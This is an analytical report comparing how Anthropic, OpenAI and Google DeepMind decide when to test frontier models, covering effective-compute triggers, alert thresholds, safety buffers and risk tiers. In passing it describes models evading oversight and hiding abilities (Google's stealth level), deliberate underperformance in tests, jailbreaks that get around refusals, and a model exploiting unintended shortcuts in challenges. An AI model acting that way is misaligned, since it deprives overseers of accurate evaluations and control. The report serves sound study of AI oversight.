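Anthropic defined effective compute only for pretrained models, so an old model could become more dangerous through better prompts or tools while its multiple stayed at 1x. Anthropic used calendar time to account for these gains because it did not yet have a more precise metric. It said research on including them in an overall measure was ongoing.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a candidate for such a metric, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A prompting method that adds 7 points then has a compute-equivalent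 gain of 10^0.7, or about 5x.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They reviewed published techniques of five kinds:

- tool use
- prompting methods
- scaffolding, which is software that organizes a model's work on a task
- choosing the best of several candidate answers
- generating better training data

Most of the techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 5x, and some by more than 20x. Fine-tuning a model to use one typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, so many people besides the developer could afford to make such improvements if they had access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

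A developer couldn't simply add these figures to its effective-compute multiple. Different techniques help with different tasks, and the gains from two techniques that fix the same weakness won't multiply. The figures are also for models from 2023, which had much less post-training than today's.

Testing only at fixed intervals can leave a sudden jump in capability unexamined for months. Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x a year from post-training amounts to about 1.7x in six months. A technique worth 5x would bring almost a year and a half of that progress at once. It could appear the week after a test, and a developer bound only by a six-month schedule would not have to test again for nearly six months. OpenAI's clause about breakthroughs explicitly covered this case, at least for breakthroughs that OpenAI considered major. Anthropic left the decision to the officer's discretion.

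The biggest jump since then came with reasoning models. Since those models appeared, Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, which corresponds to roughly 30x a year in effective compute at the average conversion rate of Ho and colleagues. The rate for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year, or between 4x and 5x in effective compute. The conversion is rough, but these figures imply that a trigger based only on pretraining would have missed more than half of the recent progress, measured in points.

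If effective compute grows 30x a year, a model reaches the 4x threshold in a little under five months. A developer that could measure all of this growth, including the part from post-training, would therefore test again before a six-month time limit. If it could measure only the growth from pretraining, it would have to rely on the time limit and would test about a month after the model had reached 4x.

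### What Anthropic got wrong under its first rule

When Anthropic replaced its original policy in October 2024, it also published a review of how well it had kept to it. It had found four shortfalls:

- It had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month interval ran out.
- It had updated the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which named the old tasks as placeholders. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, the policy required both.
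- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as repeated sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers.
- In one domain it hadn't designed its tests to establish the 6x safety buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay looks harmless, because effective compute growing 9x a year increases by less than 2% in three days, and by less than 4% even at 81x a year.

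The missing elicitation techniques could have mattered far more than the three days. If the field gains 9x a year, a test that omits a technique worth 5x underestimates the model by almost nine months of progress. Nobody has shown that the error was that large, and the omissions affected only some of the tests. Still, a compliance check of dates alone would have flagged the three days and missed the omitted techniques.

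Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling the interval between evaluations to six months. Its explanation is plausible, though the change looks convenient. Its teams had used the three extra days to refine their elicitation, and the company believed this improved the results. In the changelog, Anthropic added that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. If poor elicitation causes larger errors than infrequent testing does, it is reasonable to test less often in order to test better.

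Lengthening the interval between tests allows more untested growth when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 9x a year, moving from three months to six raises the growth between tests from 1.7x to 3x. At 81x a year, the same change raises it from 3x to 9x. In 2024 Anthropic still had the 4x multiple to trigger a test sooner if growth sped up, so the longer interval was easier to justify than it would have been alone.

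Anthropic also began systematically tracking gaps in its elicitation. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Under the new version, Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review would cover procedure, not the substance of the results, so it might confirm that a test took place on time without establishing whether the test was any good.

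### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI left out the 2x rule when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. In place of a multiple, OpenAI has a description of the systems that need testing. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
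- any agentic system, even one for internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if this makes the earlier reports no longer applicable
- an incremental update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

This list covers cases that an effective-compute multiple misses. If OpenAI released the weights of an old model, the model's capabilities wouldn't change and its multiple would still be 1x, but outsiders could fine-tune it in ways OpenAI had never tested. A distilled model can also be much more capable than its own training compute suggests.

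The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this broad scope, even though its author has little trust in OpenAI's promises in general.

The list is less exact about timing. In 2023 OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training. Now every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. OpenAI will also test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. This earlier test therefore depends on a forecast, and sudden jumps in capability are the hardest to forecast. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

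Testing just before release puts pressure on a company to rush. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has in the past rushed its evaluations to finish them without delaying deployment. The post argues that a company that isn't going to delay a release anyway would do better to rely on a safety buffer than to squeeze in all its testing beforehand.

The post also alleges that OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. If that is right, OpenAI's old trigger was weaker than its wording suggested, because even a well-timed test could have underestimated the model's capabilities.

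OpenAI gave no explicit reason for dropping the 2x rule, and its changelog doesn't list the removal among the twelve key changes. The most likely explanation is the point about advances in reasoning that OpenAI uses to justify its automated tests. If new capabilities need less training than before, training compute is a poor guide to when a model needs testing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious AI risks.

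Google DeepMind's replacement is the most detailed of the three. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company carries out a full "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model externally. It counts different versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new pretraining run therefore normally leads to a new model and a full assessment, whatever the effective-compute multiple. It is harder to decide when a later version of the same model needs another assessment.

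To answer it, Google uses what it calls a material capability change assessment. After finishing a post-training run, it compares various checkpoints with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. It considers the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A new full assessment follows if two conditions hold:

1. The new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
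2. Google believes that the change could materially undermine its justification for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google can also run quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the new version is still below the relevant levels.

This check corrects two faults of the old multiple. It takes place after post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. It compares each version with the last one Google fully assessed, so small improvements will eventually add up to a large one, as under Anthropic's 2024 rule. Google can also extend the check to models behind the frontier.

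The second condition ties the rule more closely to risk but makes it depend more on judgment. A new version that is much better at mathematics but no better at anything dangerous might have needed a full assessment under a 4x rule, but probably wouldn't under Google's. However, Google must decide whether a change affects its safety argument before doing the full assessment, which would provide the most information about the change.

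General benchmarks can also miss a narrow improvement, such as one in virology. The quick tests could catch it, but Google says only that it "may" run them.

Google's rules on when to test also have gaps. Google can skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. It sets no equally firm deadline for models it uses only in-house, although it says its risk management process runs throughout development as appropriate.

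Version 3.1 of Google's framework no longer includes the 6x multiple. Google gives no reason for the removal in the version history, which lists new capability levels, higher security requirements and "more detail on our risk management process". Google keeps the option of testing more often if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small. This is still a kind of relative trigger, but Google doesn't specify what rate would lead to more frequent testing.

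Compliance is harder to check when a policy no longer sets a numerical trigger for testing. Anthropic could report that it was three days late in 2024 because its policy named an interval. Outsiders couldn't have calculated an effective-compute multiple, but an auditor with access to the company's data could have checked whether a model had passed 4x without a test. The same auditor would find it harder to show that Google had overlooked a "material" change, or that OpenAI should have seen a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. Companies that use such terms could make compliance easier to check by recording each decision not to run a full assessment, with the evidence behind it.

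Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 went furthest in separating the testing schedule from the models. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some of those it uses internally, along with the evaluations that support the report's conclusions, so testing has to keep pace with publication. Between reports, a release needs a separate analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks the company has publicly analyzed. Anthropic no longer defines that phrase with a multiple.

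Anthropic's main stated reason for the rewrite is the danger of pausing when others don't. That explains why it loosened its commitments on safeguards, but not why it dropped a rule about when to test, since testing a model at 4x doesn't require a long pause.

Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. That is a reason to keep the tests flexible, but a company could do so and still fix the point at which it must run them.

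The only numbers left in Anthropic's schedule are calendar intervals. If effective compute grows 9x a year, it grows 1.7x to 3x in the three to six months between reports, which is less than the old multiple allowed. If it grows 81x a year, it grows 3x to 9x between reports, and whether Anthropic publishes anything sooner depends on its own judgment of what counts as significant.

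## Setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level

On any testing schedule, a model can become dangerous between two tests. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous levels to get a warning before a model reaches them. The distance between an alert threshold and the dangerous level above it is the safety buffer.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a frontier model stays below the alert threshold for a critical capability level (CCL), the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach that level. This assumption is safe only if the threshold is far enough below the CCL.

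### From threat model to response plan

Version 3.1 of Google's framework starts from a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to do severe harm. The best-documented example is the one for cybersecurity, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Staff studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. They asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate.

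Google then derives the CCL from the threat model. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 2.0 set the level more concretely, at help that cut the overall cost of such attacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company sharpened its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the most critical threats. Expected harm is closer to what people care about than attackers' costs are, but it's harder to infer from test results.

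The early warning evaluations come next and test for the specific skills in the threat model. Testers give the model the kind of software tools and extra computation that later users will probably have. In the cyber tests, the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The alert threshold is the result at which Google thinks a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google may also draw on expert opinion and other information, so the threshold needn't be a score. If a model reaches it, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, bringing in internal and external experts "as needed".

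The findings go into a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards, such as better protection of the weights and limits on what users can get from the model. But if Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

If a model reaches the CCL itself, Google must also write a safety case, an argument open to scrutiny that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body must accept the remaining risk before external release. Google's stated aim of informing governments applies only once a model reaches the CCL.

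The outline of this procedure dates from 2024, but three details have changed:

- **The buffer lost its number.** In version 1.0, Google wanted tests that a model would be sure to pass before it came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. Version 2.0 introduced the term "alert threshold" and dropped both figures.
- **The pause became weaker.** Version 1.0 covered the case where a model reached the threshold before safeguards were ready. Google would then put deployment or development on hold, or take further steps such as more precise tests. In version 2.0 the response plan "may involve" a hold. Version 3.1 has no such sentence, though it makes further development depend on Google judging the risk acceptable.
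- **The threshold became adjustable after an alert.** For a model that set off an alert while still far from the CCL, versions 2.0 and 3.0 suggested additional assessments. Version 3.1 suggests updating the threshold. All three let Google adjust thresholds if progress outran the buffer.

The glossary in version 3.1 also describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than CCLs. That may be loose wording, but it's hard to reconcile with the required buffer size calculated below.

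### Tracked capability levels

Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. Unlike an alert threshold, which warns that a model may be getting close to a CCL, a TCL marks a risk that already exists, so a model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards even if it never improves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the new levels because the earlier framework tied most of its safeguards to severe harm.

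There are two TCLs so far. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and differs from the CBRN CCL mainly in using "significant" instead of "severe". The reviewer points out that Google doesn't explain the difference. The line between the two could be ten casualties or a thousand, so two careful assessors could classify the same model differently.

The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its own deployment, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This definition is almost word for word that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which Google had earlier classed as a critical level, though an exploratory one.

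Google thus gave the level a lower designation but made stronger commitments about it. The exploratory level had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Now Google will periodically assess the risks of a model that reaches the TCL, including those from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Google also removed a second exploratory level from version 3.1, which covered models whose reasoning a monitor could no longer oversee.

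It's unclear what evidence would show that a model had reached the stealth TCL, and the reviewer calls the definition "notably vague". Google does have relevant tests. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. Google still placed it below the alert threshold for the old exploratory levels because its other results were uneven.

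Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. Its early warning evaluations also measure how close a model is to a TCL, but Google sets no result that must trigger a warning before the model reaches it. This saves effort and is reasonable for less severe harm. It is more concerning for stealth, because a model that can evade oversight might also be able to hide that ability in a test. The CBRN assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance, alongside separate assessments against the CCL and the TCL.

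### How large the buffer has to be

The buffer has to cover three things: how much models improve between tests, how much more other people can get out of a model than the testers did, and how far the measurements may be off. Each is a ratio, so they multiply:

buffer needed = growth between tests × elicitation gain × measurement error

Suppose a developer tests after every 4x rise in effective compute. Someone else finds prompts and tools worth another 2x, and the original measurement was 1.2x too low. That person is then using a model 4 × 2 × 1.2 = 9.6x beyond the one that passed the last test. If the buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level is smaller than that, the model could cross the dangerous level before the developer gets any warning.

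The last two figures are not pessimistic. Most of the techniques Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed in 2023 gave gains of more than 5x, although on particular tasks. A developer can also produce such a gain itself. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that a specialised model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, was significantly better than ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash at finding critical, well-hidden weaknesses in complex software such as Chrome and Safari.

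With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a developer that misreads the reducible loss by 1% will misestimate effective compute by about 1.2x. A 1% error in the total loss gives about 2.5x.

| Case | Growth between tests | Elicitation gain | Measurement error | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth only | 4x | 1x | 1x | 4x |
| Main example | 4x | 2x | 1.2x | 9.6x |
| Better elicitation | 4x | 5x | 1.2x | 24x |
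| Worse measurement | 4x | 2x | 2.5x | 20x |
| Six months at 9x a year | 3x | 2x | 1.2x | 7.2x |
| Six months at 81x a year | 9x | 2x | 1.2x | 22x |

Multiplying the three factors assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the elicitation gain and the measurement error are independent, a milder rule combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. This gives √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.2)²) ≈ 0.72, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.05. The buffer needed is then 4 × 2.05, or 8.2x.

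However, even a 9.6x buffer guarantees only that the alert comes no later than the dangerous level, which may leave no time to respond. If a developer needs three months to prepare safeguards and effective compute keeps growing 9x a year, the buffer must be 1.7 times as large, or about 17x. Alternatively, the developer can stop scaling until the safeguards are ready.

Google's 2024 buffer was too small by this standard. Google planned to test at every 6x increase in effective compute and wanted a 6x buffer, so growth between tests could use up the entire buffer.

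### Anthropic's 6x buffer and its yellow lines

Anthropic's 2023 policy also had a 6x buffer, with tests at every 4x increase. The company made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. This left a margin of 1.5x (6/4) beyond the testing interval, which a 2x gain from elicitation would exceed.

The policy looks better when its three-month limit between tests is taken into account. With 2x for elicitation and 1.2x for error, a 6x buffer leaves room for 2.5x growth between tests. That growth takes five months at 9x a year and just over three months at 35x a year, Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024. The buffer would therefore have been barely adequate under steady growth. A single large training run could still have passed 2.5x within weeks without setting off the 4x trigger.

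Anthropic applied the buffer with what it called yellow-line tests. These were easier tasks that a model should be able to do while it was still about 6x in effective compute below the red line, the dangerous capability itself. If a model failed the tests, training could continue until the next round of tests. If it passed, that didn't prove the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer assume the buffer remained and had to examine the model more closely or strengthen its safeguards.

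The difficulty is knowing which test score corresponds to 6x less effective compute than the red line. On a hypothetical test, a score of 60% marks the dangerous level and every doubling of effective compute adds 15 points. A 6x buffer is 2.6 doublings, or 39 points, so the yellow line belongs at 21%. For a 9.6x buffer, it belongs at 11%.

If the developer has misjudged the slope and each doubling of effective compute actually adds 25 points, a model that scores 21% would reach the dangerous level at only 2.9x its current effective compute, so a 4x step would carry it past. The developer can measure the slope only on the models it has already trained, which are weaker, and the slope may be different for stronger ones.

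A skill that appears suddenly is even harder to catch early. If a model goes from failing at it to being competent within a 5x increase in compute, a test of that skill can't give warning 6x in advance. The developer has to test an easier skill that usually appears first, and has to know how much compute separates the two.

These problems help explain why Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it couldn't predict its buffer with confidence. The same doubt applies to Google's buffer, whether or not Google publishes its size. Expressing a buffer in effective compute is a good way to work out how much room a developer needs, but nobody has shown how to convert that buffer reliably into a test score.

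### The Gemini models that reached an alert threshold

Google's model cards and safety reports from 2025 to July 2026 record alerts in two domains, cybersecurity and CBRN. In the table, "hard" means the 12 most difficult challenges in Google's original "key skills" set for cybersecurity, designed for the level of an experienced professional.

| Model | Date | Alert threshold reached | Main evidence | Finding on the CCL |
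|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Cyber | 6 of 12 hard (2.5 models, later count) | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Cyber | 4 of 12 hard | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CBRN | Expert red-teaming, no score | Not ruled out at release; later not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber | 11 of 12 hard; 0 of 13 in a new set | Not reached |
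| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber | Stronger than 3 Pro, no score | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Not stated | Extra cyber tests, no score | Cyber not reached; others unlikely |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Not stated | Extra cyber tests, no score | Cyber not reached; others unlikely |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Google responded by adding safeguards and testing more often. Google released the model in late March 2025 without a published safety report, so outsiders could not read its test results at first. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

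Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel, triggered the CBRN alert in August 2025. Google ran a full assessment because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google based the finding mainly on the model's general capabilities and on red-teaming, in which experts try to extract dangerous help from a model.

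Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios from the position of someone with few resources, then estimated how much the model would raise the chance of success and how much time it would save. They judged that it gave substantial help with some stages, compared with searching the web, but didn't reliably get an attacker past every bottleneck.

Google couldn't rule out that the model had already reached the CCL, so it released Deep Think with the safeguards it would want for a model at that level:

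- measures to stop the model giving dangerous answers
- automated monitoring of use, with human experts reviewing what it flagged
- the power to close the accounts of people who misused it
- continuing attempts by red teams to break the safeguards

An internal safety council reviewed the safety case before launch. By November, Google had concluded from further analysis that the model had not reached the CCL.

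These two alerts came at very different distances from the dangerous level. By July 2026, the cyber alert had been on for about 16 months, counting from the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no Gemini model had reached the cyber CCL. Google carried out at least three full assessments in that time. If effective compute grew 9x a year, it rose nearly 19x over those months, three times the buffer Google had aimed for in 2024. So the alert was early, though Google also changed the definition of the CCL halfway through.

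For CBRN, the first Gemini model to reach the alert threshold might already have been at the CCL, so the alert may have given no advance warning. If the later analysis is right, the model had not reached the CCL and the alert came in time. But Google couldn't know that in August 2025 and had to act as though the warning had come too late. It avoided relying on the buffer by treating an unclear result as a positive one. Two alerts are also too few to establish how much warning the method usually gives.

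For the two Flash models in the table, Google DeepMind relied on the February assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It repeated only the cyber tests, because earlier models in the series had reached the cyber alert threshold (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, 2026; Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026). It also strengthened the CBRN and cyber safeguards on 3.6 Flash.

Applying an assessment to later models uses up part of the buffer. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google still found no material improvement in the areas its framework covers, which include machine-learning research. It may have had good reasons, since the benchmark measures only part of a researcher's job. But a buffer is meant to cover this sort of jump, and the model card doesn't discuss it.

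The July record shouldn't be applied to newer models either. In late October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced Google's strongest model yet and advertised its state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills.

### Missing pass marks and tests that run out

Google often does not publish the value of its alert threshold, which makes these findings hard to check. Its reports give no pass mark for the 12 hard cyber challenges, but models that solved 4, 6 and 11 of them have all been above the threshold. The pass mark might therefore be four or fewer, although experts also contribute to the assessment.

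The gap is clearer on RE-Bench, a public set of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, all below the alert threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that threshold is, say, 1.3, which the next update would probably cross, or 3, which would leave plenty of room.

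Google says it withholds the details of its CBRN threat models to prevent misuse. That is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to a pass mark on a public benchmark.

Even a published score would need to come with the number of attempts allowed, because a model solves a challenge in these cyber tests if at least one attempt works. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 39% chance of solving the challenge in 50 attempts, and about 87% in 200. Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard challenge in August 2025. In the tests in the November report, models had between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. The Gemini 2.5 models reportedly solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, two more than Deep Think solved in August. The different numbers of attempts may or may not explain the higher score.

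Google had also made a few of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, before the August results. That was sensible, but if the pass mark stays the same while the test gets harder, the alert threshold in effect rises.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which left almost no room to measure a better model. Google had anticipated this and commissioned a second set, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. Because these scores are at or near the limits of the tests, they give little indication of how far the model was from the CCL.

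A score of zero can also rise quickly when a model improves moderately. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model gets 200 attempts. If it succeeds at each stage 10% of the time, the chance of completing the whole attack at least once is about 2%. At 20% per stage it is 27%, and at 30% it is 80%. Google could record how many stages the model completes and set an alert threshold on that number, which would give much earlier notice than a threshold on completed attacks.

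Expert judgement fills gaps left by the tests. In the CBRN case it was the main evidence, even though the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI. In the cyber case, Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the challenges it solved. Specialists read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges without the shortcuts, and counted them as solved.

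Both judgements leaned towards caution, and a purely mechanical rule might have missed the CBRN alert. But alerts that depend on judgement are hard to reproduce, because a different panel might have decided otherwise. The GovAI reviewer notes that version 3.1 doesn't specify when outside experts would take part, what information they would get, or who can block a release.

### Moving the threshold

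Google removed one alert by changing how it assesses risk. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the framework of early 2025, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory cloning problems and about the same on a virology troubleshooting benchmark.

Google says the revised method is better calibrated to real-world harm. The old CCL definition covered help that substantially increased the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. The new one covers expected harm and includes attackers with medium resources, so it isn't simply laxer.

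Google also considered new evidence. Red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time by summarising public information and left out details an attacker would need. Early results came from an outside randomised trial that compared novices doing laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. Evidence of that kind is a better guide to danger than a multiple-choice test. Google kept the CBRN safeguards in place anyway, so the change reduced protection only slightly.

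The cyber tests are the best argument for moving a threshold. The original challenges tested separate skills, such as exploiting a known weakness. A model could solve nearly all of them and still fail every attempt at a complete attack, so they were a poor proxy for the CCL. An alert based on such a test will go off for every later flagship model, so it will no longer distinguish the one that needs attention. Staff who see the same alert five times in a row may also stop taking it seriously.

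Raising the alert threshold shrinks the buffer unless the dangerous level (the CCL) turns out to be further away as well. If a developer with a 9.6x buffer moves the alert to a point that takes 3x more effective compute to reach, and the CCL hasn't moved, the remaining buffer is 3.2x, which is less than the 4x growth between tests. To justify raising the threshold, the developer therefore has to show that its estimate of the CCL has moved at least as far, and a model passing the test without incident doesn't show this.

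Version 3.1 requires Google to find that the risks are acceptable and the model is distant from the CCL. Those are the right criteria, but Google itself judges whether they are met, at a time when a favorable finding makes a release easier. The framework also doesn't specify who approves a new alert threshold or require Google to announce one.

A stricter rule would require the developer to set the new threshold before testing the next model, and to publish the old and new values with the reason for the change. The developer would also keep running the old test on the next few models and report both results. Readers know that a CBRN alert disappeared between August and November 2025 because Google said so in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. While thresholds are unpublished and the company has no duty to announce changes, another alert could disappear without anyone outside the company noticing.

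## Sorting models into tiers and deciding under doubt

OpenAI sorts models into tiers instead of setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does. A model's tier determines which safeguards it needs and how early it needs them. A model is either in a tier or not, but the test results often fit both answers, so a lot depends on what the developer does when it can't tell.

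### From four levels to two

In December 2023 OpenAI had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. It planned to rate each model in every risk category twice, before and after adding safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

OpenAI planned to get the rating after safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. It dropped this approach in version 2 of its framework, calling it flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions gets a reassuringly low score when a tester simply asks them, but users can get around refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed for that purpose, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. OpenAI now tries to measure what the model could do without its refusals, and judges the safeguards separately.

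Version 2, from April 2025, kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said that Low and Medium had played no operational part in its work, which is mostly fair, since a move from Low to Medium triggered nothing. But such a move let outsiders see that a model was getting closer to a level that mattered, and the two-tier scheme has no equivalent.

OpenAI also narrowed the list of risks it rates. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It dropped persuasion because it thinks persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument "entirely unpersuasive".

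A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases the thresholds in two of the three categories and omits the third, AI self-improvement.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with lab equipment and no human |
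| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, automates finding and exploiting useful flaws, or otherwise removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a good choice because the baseline doesn't rise as people get used to better chatbots.

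Other parts of the wording are looser. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also raises a concern about the word "automating" in the cyber threshold, since a model could make human hackers far more effective long before it replaces them. It adds that the Critical threshold for cyber sounds extremely high.

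A model rated High needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. Under the April 2025 rule for models rated Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

It hadn't written that standard yet. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it got one.

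### Who puts a model in a tier

Each of OpenAI's automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests a model may have reached a tier. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the model has actually reached it, based on the results and everything else the group knows, including how sound the tests were. The group can also ask for deeper research.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

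### Acting without a clear answer

Failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools used in the test. Models may also underperform in tests on purpose.

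A framework therefore needs a default for unclear cases. Suppose a developer tests four successive models and puts the chance that each is above a threshold at 1%, 12%, 55% and 97%. If it adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that a model is above the threshold, it acts at the fourth model. If it adds them unless it is 95% sure that the model is below, it acts at the second, even though the threshold and test results are the same.

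Which default is right depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless and H the extra harm from leaving a dangerous model without them. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, adding safeguards is worth it when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 19 times the cost, the developer should act once p exceeds 5%, but if the two are equal, it should wait until p reaches 50%. A developer can therefore reasonably add monitoring on a "cannot rule out" finding but want more evidence before halting a whole research programme, because C is much larger for a halt.

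The default also affects how hard a developer will look for danger. Weak tests save a company money when it has to act only on proof of danger. Requiring it to act unless it can show safety makes weak tests expensive, which gives it a reason to improve them.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic treated a model as above any threshold unless the company could show otherwise. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it released Opus 4 with the stronger protections that the threshold called for.

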